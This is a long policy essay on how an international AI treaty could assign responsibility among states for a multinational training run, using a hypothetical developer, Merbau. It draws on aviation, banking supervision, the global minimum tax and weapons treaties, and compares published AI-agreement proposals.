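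Shared liability would give each host state a reason to check what happens at the other sites. Suppose the run causes $600 million in damage. Thailand, with 15,000 of the 60,000 chips, could have to pay all of it and then recover $450 million from the other states, if they had agreed to divide the cost by number of chips. Thai officials would want to know what was happening in Malaysia before they let Merbau start. In the earlier version of this example, every site stayed below the reporting threshold and no host had reason to ask about the other sites.

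The likeness to a satellite ends once training has finished. A satellite is one object, and tracking stations can usually follow it. Copies of Merbau's model need not carry the registration number, and someone else might retrain one for a new purpose. It would then be unclear whether the registering state was still responsible for that copy.

Permanent liability would also be harsher for AI. Thailand could have to pay in 2036 for a cyberattack by strangers using stolen weights because it had hosted a quarter of the training for 100 days. Investigators might not be able to prove which model the attackers had used. Few governments would accept a data centre on those terms. A treaty could limit the host's liability to damage during the training run, including theft of the weights from its site, and make the registering state liable for later use.

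### When the airline is in another country

The Chicago Convention of 1944 gives an aircraft the nationality of the state where it is registered. Under Article 18, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in more than one state, though its registration can move from one state to another. If an Irish company leases a plane to a Brazilian airline, each might be able to register it at home, but they have to choose one country. That state certifies that the plane is fit to fly and issues or validates the pilots' licences.

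This worked well when airlines mostly flew planes registered at home. With international leasing, Irish officials could be responsible for the condition of a plane that flew between Brazilian cities every day and rarely came near Ireland. Article 83 bis, which governments adopted in 1980 and which came into force in 1997, lets the state of registry transfer some of its duties:

1. The aircraft must be on lease or under a similar arrangement, and the airline's principal place of business must be in another member state.
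2. The two governments agree on which duties to transfer. They can choose only from those concerning the rules of the air, radio licences, airworthiness and crew licences.
3. The state of registry is relieved of responsibility for the duties it has transferred.
4. Other members have to recognise the change only once the International Civil Aviation Organization has registered and published the agreement, or one of the two governments has told them about it directly.

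The plane stays on the Irish register and keeps Irish nationality. Brazil takes over the duties that need inspectors near the plane.

The system broke down in Russia in 2022. Russian airlines were flying hundreds of leased aircraft from the register of Bermuda, a British territory. Under an Article 83 bis agreement, Russia had taken over some duties while Bermuda remained responsible for airworthiness. After Russia invaded Ukraine, sanctions disrupted Bermuda's safety oversight, and in March Bermuda suspended the planes' airworthiness certificates. Russia then passed a law that let its airlines put foreign-owned planes on the Russian register without the owners' consent. Many planes were on two registers, contrary to Article 18, and kept flying inside Russia, where Bermuda could not ground them.

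### Moving duties from the home state to the host state

An AI version of Article 83 bis would first assign duties to the developer's home state, then let it transfer listed duties to the state where the data centre is located. Singapore could ask Malaysia to count the chips, compare their use with the declared run, admit inspectors and cut the power in an emergency. Singapore would keep the work that depends on company records, including checking who controls Merbau. It could also keep responsibility for assessing the safety plan, unless Malaysia had people qualified to do it.

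This would solve the problem of Singapore's unanswered letter to Malaysia. Before the run began, the two governments would have agreed who could shut it down, and the treaty's secretariat would have a copy of the agreement. If Malaysia ignored an emergency, it would be breaching its own duty instead of merely failing to help Singapore.

The transfer of duties from the home state to the host state should not be automatic. A host state that wants the data-centre business might accept duties it cannot perform, and a home state might want to give them up. Aviation reduces this risk with detailed common standards and international audits of national authorities. Engineers in Brazil and Ireland can look up how often a part needs inspection, but governments have no equivalent manual for deciding whether a new AI model is safe to train. The secretariat could check whether the host is competent before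 the home state gives up any responsibility.

A training run may also use sites in more than one country. If Merbau trains in three host states, Singapore needs an agreement with each and should itself keep the duty to add up the computing used across all three. An emergency stop has to work at every site, because if it worked at only one, Merbau could continue training at the other two.

Bermuda's experience is a warning for any home state that transfers its duties. Singapore could withdraw its approval if Malaysia let a dangerous run continue, but Malaysian officials would still control the building. The treaty would therefore need to let Singapore then call on other members to act. The operator's home state could order the account closed, and supplier states could refuse replacement chips.

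## Treaties and accords that make several states answer: banking, tax and weapons control

If Singapore needs other governments' help to stop a run, the treaty must settle how the states divide the work or which of them acts first. Bank supervisors wrote rules on this after a scandal in 1991.

### The bank that nobody supervised

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. When it closed, it had about 380 offices in nearly 70 countries, according to *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. BCCI's holding company and one of its two main banks were chartered in Luxembourg, and the other main bank in the Cayman Islands, but for most of BCCI's life its managers ran the whole group from London.

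*The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate subcommittee's report on the bank BCCI, explains why no government supervised the whole group. Officials in Luxembourg said that 98 per cent of the group's activity lay outside their jurisdiction. The Cayman authorities did not regulate the banks they licensed. The Bank of England, then Britain's bank supervisor, considered BCCI a foreign bank and expected Luxembourg to lead its supervision. For years BCCI had separate auditors for its Luxembourg and Cayman operations, so no auditor saw all the books.

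BCCI's supervisors knew about the gap in its oversight. In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that BCCI set up a separate British company, which would have made the Bank of England the lead regulator. The Bank discouraged the idea, and one of its directors later told Parliament, "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate." In December 1985 the Bank's examiners spent a week in BCCI's offices. One of them wrote in a memo that BCCI's real head office was in the City of London, and proposed giving BCCI a better legal status in Britain if it moved that office elsewhere.

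Luxembourg then pressed for a *college*, a group of supervisors from different countries who meet to oversee one bank. The college formed in 1987 and first met in April 1988. Its members discussed very large loans to a few borrowers but did not ask for a timetable to reduce them. A year later the auditor, Price Waterhouse, told the college that some of the biggest borrowers were not paying interest, but the college still made no specific demands.

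In April 1990 Price Waterhouse reported to the Bank of England that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful". The Bank tried to rescue BCCI with money from Abu Dhabi, whose government and ruling family were major shareholders. It let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, and for months it withheld from the US Federal Reserve what it knew about certain loans. Supervisors in several countries closed BCCI on 5 July 1991, after a further report of widespread fraud. By then a New York prosecutor was close to indicting BCCI.

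Lord Justice Bingham, who led the British inquiry into BCCI, concluded that the Bank of England had relied on Luxembourg for too long, according to Hansard (1992), the record of Parliament. Like Merbau, BCCI was registered in one country and did its important work in others. A duty to consult would not have helped much, because Luxembourg did consult the Bank of England, which turned it down.

### A home supervisor for the group, and a host that can refuse

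A year after the closure, a committee of bank supervisors from leading economies published the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992). There are four standards:

1. A capable home authority should supervise every international bank and banking group as a whole, using information on its worldwide business.
2. A bank should open an office or subsidiary abroad only if both the home and host authorities have agreed.
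3. The home authority should be able to gather information from the bank's foreign offices, by inspecting them or in some other way.
4. A host authority that finds any of this missing can restrict the bank or keep it out.

The standards also cover banks whose home country differs from their parent's. The host asks whether the bank's home authority has agreed, and that authority asks the parent's home authority. Under similar rules for AI developers, Malaysia would need Singapore's consent before Merbau opened a site, and Singapore would need China's. The home authority must also be able to prevent corporate structures that hinder supervision, so Singapore could refuse one that hid who controlled Merbau.

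An authority that thinks the default division of duties does not suit a particular bank must raise the matter, and the two authorities are then supposed to agree on who is best placed to lead. An authority that says nothing is taken to have accepted the default.

They may not agree, as in 1985, so the fourth standard is the most important. A host that doubts the home authority should keep the bank out, unless it is willing to supervise the local offices itself. Under this rule, the Bank of England could not have kept treating BCCI as Luxembourg's responsibility. It would have had to either restrict the bank or supervise its local offices itself.

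Supervising only one country's offices would be less useful for AI. Even if Malaysia examined its own site perfectly, it would see less than half of Merbau's three-country run. A Malaysian government that distrusts the home state should therefore refuse the run unless it can see records from the other sites.

The 1992 standards were not a treaty, and the Basel Committee could not punish anyone for ignoring them. Host countries enforced them by controlling entry to their markets. In 1991 the US Congress had already barred new foreign banks whose home country did not supervise the whole group. But *The Regulators* objected that a bank could still come from a country whose supervision was formally complete but lax. Secrecy laws were another obstacle. The Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) made further proposals because supervisors had trouble applying the standards.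 Later banking principles have replaced the standards but keep the division between home and host.

A home supervisor can also be too small for the job. In 2008 the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed while about 300,000 British savers had money in Icesave, its online branch. European rules had left most supervision of that branch to Iceland, whose three largest banks had assets of roughly ten times the country's annual output. The British government paid most of the savers itself and recovered the money later. If a small state became home to a leading AI developer, other governments would have reason to check that state's inspectors before relying on them.

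### What a college can do

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments called for a college of supervisors for every major cross-border bank. The home supervisor usually chairs it, and the supervisors of important foreign subsidiaries attend. They compare findings, plan joint inspections and prepare for a crisis. A college normally has no power of its own, so each member has to act under its national law.

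EU law goes further by specifying who decides when supervisors disagree. The supervisors in a college have four months to reach a joint decision on how much capital a group needs. If they fail, the home supervisor decides for the group as a whole and each host supervisor decides for the subsidiary in its country. The European Banking Authority can settle a dispute between them.

A college for Merbau could bring together Singapore, the three host states, the United States as the operator's home state, and the United Kingdom. Its members could add up the computing at all three sites in one meeting. They would need a deadline measured in days, like the European one, because the whole run takes 100 days.

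The developer should have no say over which supervisors attend the meetings. At the first meeting on BCCI, the supervisors considered adding members, perhaps including the United States. Swaleh Naqvi, one of the bank's top managers, objected that a larger college would be unmanageable. *The Regulators* gives a more likely motive. BCCI had secretly bought an American bank, and if the United States had joined, the Federal Reserve would have noticed the loans behind the purchase.

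But the college was of some use. A speaker in the House of Commons said the scale of the fraud began to emerge only after one auditor took over the worldwide accounts and the supervisors started to meet (Hansard (1992)).

### A tax that passes from state to state

The global minimum tax ranks states, and each can collect only what those ranked before it have left uncollected. More than 135 governments joined the agreement behind it in 2021 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The tax aims to make large multinational groups pay at least 15 per cent on their profits in each country. Governments do not have to adopt it, but those that do must follow the common rules. More than 65 countries had begun to implement the tax by January 2026, according to CommBank's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026).

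The OECD's *Minimum Tax Implementation Handbook (Pillar Two)* (2023) explains how to calculate the minimum tax, which covers groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. A group works out its tax rate separately for each country. Where the rate is below 15 per cent, the group owes a *top-up tax* on its profits there above an allowance for local staff and physical assets. The allowance reduces the tax on profits from real activity, because the tax is aimed mainly at income that a group can easily shift on paper, such as licence fees.

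States collect in this order:

1. The state where the group reports the low-taxed profit can collect the top-up through a local tax.
2. If it does not, the claim goes to the state of the ultimate parent. An illustration in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2024) deals with a top parent whose state has no such rule. The claim then moves to the next parent down the chain.
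3. If no parent's state collects, other states where the group operates can raise its taxes there and share the amount.

Suppose Merbau's group has revenue of €2 billion and reports €100 million of profit in Singapore, where a tax incentive cuts its tax to €5 million. Its rate there is 5 per cent, 10 points below the 15 per cent minimum. It has a payroll of €4 million in Singapore and physical assets worth €16 million. The long-run allowance is 5 per cent of each, or €1 million in total. The top-up tax is 10 per cent of the remaining €99 million of profit, or €9.9 million.

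The Chinese parent owns all of Merbau through a holding company in Abu Dhabi. The group also has 30 employees in London and 10 in Paris, with €6 million of physical assets in each city. The last-resort rule gives equal weight to employees and assets. The United Kingdom has 75 per cent of these employees and 50 per cent of these assets, so its share is 62.5 per cent.

| Which states have adopted the relevant rule | Who collects the €9.9 million |
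|---|---|
| Singapore has a local top-up tax | Singapore |
| Singapore does not, but China taxes parent companies | China |
| Neither does, but the United Arab Emirates taxes parent companies | United Arab Emirates |
| None of them does, but the UK and France have the last-resort rule | UK €6.2 million, France €3.7 million |

If Singapore declined to collect the €9.9 million, the company would save nothing, because the money would go to another treasury instead. The first state therefore has a strong reason to collect the tax, and Singapore has had a local top-up tax since 2025. Ireland, long known for low corporate taxes, expects €5 billion from the 15 per cent rate in 2027 and about €3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

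Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, asks whether this shows that the system is working or whether states will now compete for companies in other ways, such as new incentives. A state might collect the tax and hand much of it back as a subsidy. The rules try to prevent this by refusing to recognise a local top-up tax that comes with related benefits, but this works only if someone notices the connection. A host state could similarly carry out every AI inspection on schedule and never find anything wrong.

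The incentive is harder to copy. If Malaysia skipped an inspection and Singapore did it instead, Malaysia would save money and might please a customer. A treaty could charge the developer a fee and pay it to whichever state did the work. Merbau's 100-day run on 60,000 chips costs $288 million at $2 per chip per hour, so a 1 per cent fee would raise $2.9 million. That would pay for inspectors but would have little influence on a government hoping to attract billions in data-centre investment.

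Tax authorities also have more time to act. Groups report their figures by country on a standard return, which governments exchange, so a state further down the order can see what the first one failed to collect. The first returns were due in mid-2026 for profits made in 2024. A state can still collect tax owed for 2024 in 2026, but a training run from 2024 would have finished long before then.

### What the United States obtained

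In January 2025 President Trump signed an order declaring that the tax agreement had "no force or effect" in the United States (Albany Advertiser (2026)). That spring, Congress considered retaliatory taxes on investors from countries that applied the agreement's last-resort rule to American companies. In June the G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the second and third steps, and Congress dropped the proposed taxes.

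The wider group of countries adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026, on the stated ground that American law already taxed domestic and foreign profits firmly enough (Mayer Brown, 2026). Other countries can qualify too. According to Grant Thornton, the main conditions are a corporate tax rate of at least 20 per cent, a minimum tax of at least 15 per cent, and a system that taxes foreign income. But Bloomberg Government's *Pillar Two* noted that only the American system had qualified at that point.

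If Merbau's ultimate parent were American and the group chose to use the exemption, Singapore could still collect its €9.9 million. Simmons & Simmons' *Pillar Two side-by-side arrangements* confirms that local top-up taxes continue to apply. If Singapore did not collect the money, the later steps would yield nothing, even though the United Kingdom and France had the last-resort rule. The United States might tax some of the profit under its own law, but that law pools a group's foreign income, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another.

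Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* argues that the exemption materially weakened the backstop. The United States stopped other governments from stepping in after it, but the state where the profit arose kept its first claim to tax it. The United States would be in an even stronger position in talks on AI, because it has most of the leading developers and most of the computing capacity. It could well demand that other members accept American supervision of American developers as sufficient. A treaty could prepare for this by setting the conditions for such recognition in advance and letting members withdraw it. Conditions negotiated afterwards, under threat of retaliation, would probably follow whatever American law already required.

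### Chemical weapons: people abroad, but not companies

Weapons treaties mostly have no order of precedence. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, agreed in 1993, gives each member three duties:

1. It must forbid people and companies to do anything the convention prohibits on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction.
2. It must not permit such activities in any place under its control.
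3. It must extend its criminal law to prohibited acts committed "anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality".

A natural person is a human being, not a company, so the convention requires Germany to be able to prosecute a German chemist who makes nerve gas abroad, but not a German company that does the same.

If a German company's subsidiary made the gas in another member state, that state would have to stop it. Germany would have to prosecute any Germans involved. It would also have to act against the parent if the parent had helped from Germany, because the convention prohibits assistance and the help took place on German territory. If the subsidiary's local managers had acted alone, Germany would have no duty to punish either company.

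Help that a company gives from its home country is often easier to prove than what it does abroad. In the 1980s the West German company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, while claiming that the project was in Hong Kong. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not exist yet, but in 1990 a German court sentenced the company's managing director to five years in prison for breaking export and tax laws.

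States can do more than a treaty requires. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 also covers what British-registered companies do abroad, but not what their foreign-registered subsidiaries do there.

The convention also requires members to supervise legitimate work with toxic chemicals. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide to national laws, explains that this duty applies on a state's territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Companies must report to a national authority, which declares their plants to the international inspectorate.

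### Nuclear material: the state where it is

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept *safeguards*, checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model text for safeguards agreements, covers material in all peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere".

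The last phrase refers to control by the state. It would cover a secret reactor that a government ran in another country, but normally not a private company's foreign subsidiary, unless "jurisdiction" includes a state's authority over its companies abroad. In practice states account for the material on their own territory. Urenco, which enriches uranium, has its parent company in England and a plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. The Dutch government and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, answer to the IAEA for the uranium at Almelo, although the British government owns a third of the parent.

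The model agreement also makes the exporting state responsible for material until the importing state takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives. The two states agree on the exact point. A state does not become responsible merely because a shipment crosses its territory. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to model weights that a developer declares and moves to another member state, but an undeclared copy would leave no shipping records.

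The two approaches lead to different results if Merbau's own subsidiary carries out a forbidden run in Malaysia.

| State | Duty on the chemical weapons model | Duty on the nuclear safeguards model |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Forbid the run and prosecute the subsidiary and its staff | Declare the site and admit inspectors |
| Singapore | Prosecute its citizens who took part, and Merbau for any help from Singapore | None, unless "jurisdiction" covers its companies abroad |
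| China | Prosecute its citizens who took part, and the parent for any help from China | None, unless Chinese officials controlled the run |
| United Kingdom | Prosecute British researchers who took part, and anyone who helped from London | None |

Both texts also cover territory in a host state that another state controls. If the United States ran the Malaysian site as a data embassy, such a clause could make the US government answer for it too.

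### Waiting for another state to act

The chemical weapons model leaves fewer gaps, because the researchers in London would face prosecution even if Malaysia did nothing. But when several governments can act, each may hope that another will take on the work, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma.

In a simple example, a dangerous run would cost each of two states $100 million, and either could stop it by spending $25 million. Each must decide without knowing the other's choice. If there is a 25 per cent chance that the other state waits, a state's expected loss from waiting is $25 million, the same as the cost of acting, so it has no reason to prefer either. If both states wait with that probability, the run goes ahead 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 per cent, of the time.

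With five states, the chance that the other four all wait must be 25 per cent. Each state then waits about 71 per cent of the time, since 0.71 to the fourth power is roughly 0.25. The chance that all five wait is about 18 per cent, so adding three states capable of stopping the run has nearly tripled the risk that nobody does. Real governments differ in how much they would lose by acting and can talk to each other, which helps. BCCI's supervisors could also talk to each other, but each still preferred someone else to take the lead.

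Rules that make a single state responsible, like the one for registering satellites, keep states from waiting for each other to act, but they leave a gap if the chosen state fails. An order of precedence can reduce both problems, provided that the second state finds out in time that the first has not acted. That is easier in tax, where a shortfall appears on a return, than in AI, where a second state such as Singapore might see no sign that an inspection was missed.

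A treaty could require Malaysia to file an inspection report within five days of the start of a run. If no report had arrived, the secretariat would tell the other members on the sixth day, and the duty to act would pass to the next state. That state would need some way to affect the run, so the operator's home state might be a better second choice than Singapore for an emergency stop.

A deadline would show whether Malaysia had filed its report, but not whether the report was reliable. Price Waterhouse certified BCCI's accounts in 1990 after telling the Bank of England about false transactions, and depositors had no way to know about them. The states next in line would therefore need to see the evidence behind Malaysia's report and be able to send their own inspectors to check some of it.

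## What proposals for AI agreements say, and what they leave unassigned

An inspection deadline for Malaysia works only if the treaty makes Malaysia the first state responsible. Published proposals for AI agreements seldom specify the order in which states are responsible. Most rely on the word "jurisdiction" to connect a developer with a government.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". Certified states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell chips to those states. The proposal does not cover AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

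*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors it above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. This threshold is roughly a fiftieth of the amount that triggers the American remote-access rule.

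The other two proposals are less like treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how inspectors could check for cheating. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for hard caps on the computing used to train and run AI, with national rules first and international ones later.

### The words that tie Merbau to a state

| What the rule concerns | Wording | Proposal | State it points to for Merbau |
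|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the IAIO to monitor a company | "the state which holds jurisdiction over those firms" | Trager and colleagues | Singapore, and arguably China or Malaysia |
| Penalties for a company | "the home state" | Trager and colleagues | Singapore or China |
| Imports | "trained in an IAIO-certified jurisdiction" | Trager and colleagues | Malaysia |
| Training runs | "any entity within its jurisdiction" | Scher and colleagues | Singapore, and arguably others |
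| Chip clusters | "within their jurisdiction" | Scher and colleagues | Malaysia, and arguably the United States |
| Access to a suspected site | "the nation in which the site is present" | Scher and colleagues | Malaysia |
| Limits on companies | "private companies within its territory" | Baker and colleagues | Singapore for Merbau, Malaysia for the operator's subsidiary |

Only the rules on imports and suspected sites clearly identify one state. Trager and colleagues give no test for which state has jurisdiction over a multinational or counts as its home. They take civil aviation as a model. American regulators rate how well a foreign government supervises its airlines, and can ban all of that country's airlines if the rating is poor. This works because each airline holds a licence from a particular state, and AI developers have no equivalent licence.

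The import rule depends on where the training took place, so applying it doesn't require deciding the developer's nationality. Merbau's three-country run would presumably need certificates for Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, whoever owned the company.

Scher and colleagues do not define "jurisdiction" either. It could mean only a state's territory, or it could also cover its companies and citizens abroad. Article I obliges members to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", which would be repetitive if both words meant territory. But when Scher and colleagues explain how members would find existing chips, they describe each country searching inside its own borders.

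Singapore has a duty on either reading. Merbau is registered there, so Singapore must not permit it to train above the limit, and the article does not limit this duty to training in Singapore. China has a duty only if jurisdiction includes control through a parent company. Malaysia could argue that Merbau has no office there and that the operator, which does have one, only rents out machines and conducts no training. Malaysia would still have to declare the cluster and prevent forbidden development on its territory.

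Members must also report a run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. The draft has no rule for who files the report when several members qualify, so each could assume that another has filed it.

The draft partly makes up for this by putting inspectors from both the United States and China at the site. Both must approve a monitored run in writing, whichever state the developer belongs to. Suppose Merbau puts all 60,000 of its chips in the Malaysian data centre. Together they perform 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a run using all of them would pass the monitoring threshold in seven minutes and the threshold for the ban in under 12 hours. If the site had been declared, the inspectors would already be there when the run began.

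An undeclared site is harder to inspect. Another member would have to request a challenge inspection, and Malaysia would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in. By then Merbau would have broken the ban. The inspection also needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China, so China could block an inspection of a company with a Chinese parent, and the United States could block one at an American operator's site.

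### Subsidiaries and staff

The draft's rules on chip sales depend mostly on where the buyer is located. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State". A Singapore company's subsidiary in a non-member country could not buy them, but a foreign company's subsidiary in a member country could, under monitoring.

The sales rule does not help with chips that a subsidiary already has. Suppose Malaysia never joins, and the American operator installed its 60,000 chips there before the treaty took effect. If jurisdiction covers a state's companies abroad, the United States must make the operator move the chips into a monitored facility, and it can start with an order to the head office in Seattle. If jurisdiction means territory, no member has that duty. Members could still impose sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII would let them sabotage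 or attack the site if they had credible evidence of a forbidden run. A clearer definition of jurisdiction could make that last resort less likely.

The draft deals better with a host that leaves than with one that never joins. A departing member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters or make them permanently unusable.

For research, Scher and colleagues want each state to answer for its own part, rather than choosing one responsible state. Members must prevent entities within their jurisdiction from doing prohibited research, and must not help such research, for example by funding, hosting, supervising or teaching it. They mention the case of a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third.

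Merbau fits this description closely. Singapore would answer for the company that pays for the research, the United Kingdom for the researchers in London, and Malaysia for the machines, so none of them could pass the whole responsibility to another. But each government may see only something harmless: Singapore a payroll, the United Kingdom people working at computers, and Malaysia encrypted traffic. The treaty's technical body would have to combine this information, which requires reports that identify the same project.

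The draft leaves a bigger gap for researchers who move abroad. It bases several articles on the Chemical Weapons Convention but omits that convention's duty to extend criminal law to nationals abroad. A British researcher could move to a non-member country and continue the research there, and the United Kingdom would have no clear duty to prosecute. The draft lets "the researcher's home state" oversee interviews with inspectors but does not specify whether "home" means citizenship or residence.

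Adding a clause on nationals would probably not overwhelm prosecutors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and think a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. But the clause would have to define the forbidden research precisely, because a term like "adjacent" is too vague to support a conviction.

### When the host has not joined

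Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, certified states would refuse to import products made with Merbau's model if it was trained in Malaysia and Malaysia was uncertified. Merbau could lose most of its customers if the EU adopted the rule. The proposal does not specify whether a state such as Singapore can lose its certificate because one of its companies trained in an uncertified country.

Certified states would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres or operators with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators could not serve an unlicensed company. These licences could stop the Malaysian run if they applied abroad. Singapore could license Merbau on condition that it trained only in certified states, or the United States could make its operator follow the same rules at every foreign site, but Trager and colleagues require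 neither.

The import ban also needs evidence of where the training happened. One method they discuss is a chain of custody, a set of records that tracks a product from its origin, like those kept for some certified timber. But model weights do not show where a developer produced them. Merbau could train in Malaysia, carry out a short final stage in Singapore and declare only the Singapore stage. That would break the rule, which covers the whole supply chain, but a customs officer could not detect it by examining the product.

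Certification does give governments a reason to supervise their companies. The proposal is partly modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which grades countries' rules against money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but they admit that its effect on money laundering is hard to measure. Certifiers might also be reluctant to withdraw a country's certificate, because this would penalise all of its AI developers. If Singapore lost its certificate over Merbau, every other AI developer in Singapore would lose its export markets too.

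Baker and colleagues ask how to get commitments from all the states that host large amounts of AI computing. A host outside the agreement could misuse the chips itself or rent them to a member that wants to cheat. They suggest three ways to bring hosts in or limit what they have:

- Export controls and energy policy could keep AI hardware concentrated in cooperative states.
- International talks and joint research could build agreement about the risks.
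- Members could apply pressure, from sanctions and the loss of shared AI benefits to the withdrawal of security guarantees or, at the extreme, attacks.

The first option, stopping chip sales, works best before a data centre exists. If members stopped selling chips to Malaysia today, the 60,000 already there could still perform about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, enough for seven training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. Sanctions might work faster, but they would also harm businesses unrelated to AI.

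A host can also accept inspection without becoming a member. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits the IAEA's inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories. Malaysia could sign such an agreement for its large data centres even if its government did not want to join a coalition run by the United States and China.

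Aguirre would build some limits into the chips, much as phones have built-in security features. A chip that blocked oversized training runs would block them in Malaysia too, whether or not Malaysia had joined the agreement. But someone would have to control the settings, and if that were an American chip designer, the United States would gain power over foreign sites without having to answer for what happened there. Putting these limits in place would also take time. Baker and colleagues warn that existing security features may be easy to defeat, and that owners may need to replace insecure chips.

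Aguirre also wants strict liability for developers of the most dangerous systems, so they would have to pay for harm even if no one proved they were careless. A victim could then sue Merbau without asking any state to take responsibility. The victim would still need to find a court with authority over the company, and the company would need to have assets to collect from.

### Dividing the blame

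If inspectors discover that Merbau has carried out an unreported run, they may not know whether it deceived the cloud operator, whether the operator helped, or whether Malaysian officials protected both. Baker and colleagues propose using reporting duties to tell these cases apart, because a cloud operator can usually notice a violation on its own machines before an international inspector does, and a host government can often notice one on its territory. Inspectors would then suspect the party named in a report, or the operator or government that failed to make one.

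| What happened | Likely conclusion | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator told Malaysia, and Malaysia told the inspectors | Merbau broke the rules alone | The operator helped, then reported Merbau when discovery seemed likely |
| The operator told Malaysia, but Malaysia told nobody | Malaysia protected the run | An overworked office missed the report |
| The operator stayed silent, but Malaysia noticed and reported the run | The operator was complicit | Merbau hid behind several shell companies |
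| Nobody reported | The operator or Malaysia was complicit | Merbau deceived both |

A host government's silence about a violation is stronger evidence of its guilt when an honest government would probably have noticed the violation. Suppose host governments back 10 of every 100 violations and never report those. If honest governments detect and report 90 per cent of the other 90, they miss nine. That leaves 19 unreported violations, and the host government is guilty in 10 of them, or 53 per cent. If honest governments detect only 30 per cent, they miss 63, and the host government is guilty in 10 of 73 unreported violations, or 14 per cent. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence against a country with experienced inspectors than against one with none.

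The reporting duty would also make a breach by Malaysia easier to prove, regardless of these odds. Without it, other governments would have to show that Malaysian officials directed the run or were careless. If the treaty required Malaysia to pass on an operator's warning within two days, a dated warning that it ignored would prove a breach, whatever its officials intended.

A party's own report should count for less if it arrives late. An operator gives up a customer by reporting Merbau on the first day. If it waits until the ninetieth, it has already collected most of the rent and may only be trying to escape punishment.

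It also matters who receives the reports. Aguirre wants standard methods for measuring and reporting the computing used for AI models, and Baker and colleagues would have both the owners and the users of large clusters make declarations. Suppose the operator reports renting 60,000 chips to Merbau for 100 days, or 6 million chip-days, while Merbau reports using 2.5 million. If each company reports only to its home country's agency, the United States has the first figure and Singapore the second, and neither sees the gap of 3.5 million. An international agency that received both reports would see it.

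Some gaps will have innocent causes, such as idle or broken chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the doubtful site or company more closely. If that fails, they could demand more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty. At $2 per chip per hour, a ten-day shutdown of Merbau's 60,000 chips would cost about $29 million. A treaty would need to specify who pays if Merbau turns out to be innocent, and which government must carry out the order.

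These methods are less useful for working out who owns a developer. Baker and colleagues concentrate on models, data and code, and do not claim to cover rules about company ownership. Inspectors with perfect access to Merbau's chips might still not know whether China or the United Arab Emirates controlled the developer.

### Five rules for the same run

Applying different rules to one case is a simpler test. Suppose the treaty forbids runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until an inspector has approved the safety plan, and Merbau starts without approval on its 60,000 chips in Malaysia. The run would cross the threshold early on the 49th day. The Chinese parent controls Merbau, and all the states involved are members.

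The first three rules each make one state responsible, based on where the developer is incorporated, where its ultimate parent is or where the computing is located. Under the fourth rule, sponsorship, both Singapore and China must certify Merbau, and members must stop their data centres and cloud companies from serving an uncertified developer. The last rule makes the host state responsible first and passes the duty to the state of incorporation if the host misses its deadline. States that a rule doesn't mention may help but don't have to.

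| Rule | Who answers | Who can enforce | What it misses | How Merbau could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Singapore | Singapore, against the company's money and any local directors | The building and the chips | Register in a non-member state |
| Ultimate parent | China | China, through the parent | The site, and developers with no clear controller | Have the parent sell control to a non-member's company |
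| Compute location | Malaysia | Malaysia, at the site | Company records, staff and copies of the weights | Split the run among hosts, or move it to a non-member |
| Sponsorship | Singapore and China | Both, by refusing a certificate; Malaysia and the United States, by having service refused | Dangerous runs that both sponsors approve | Hide who controls it, or use a non-member's site and operator |
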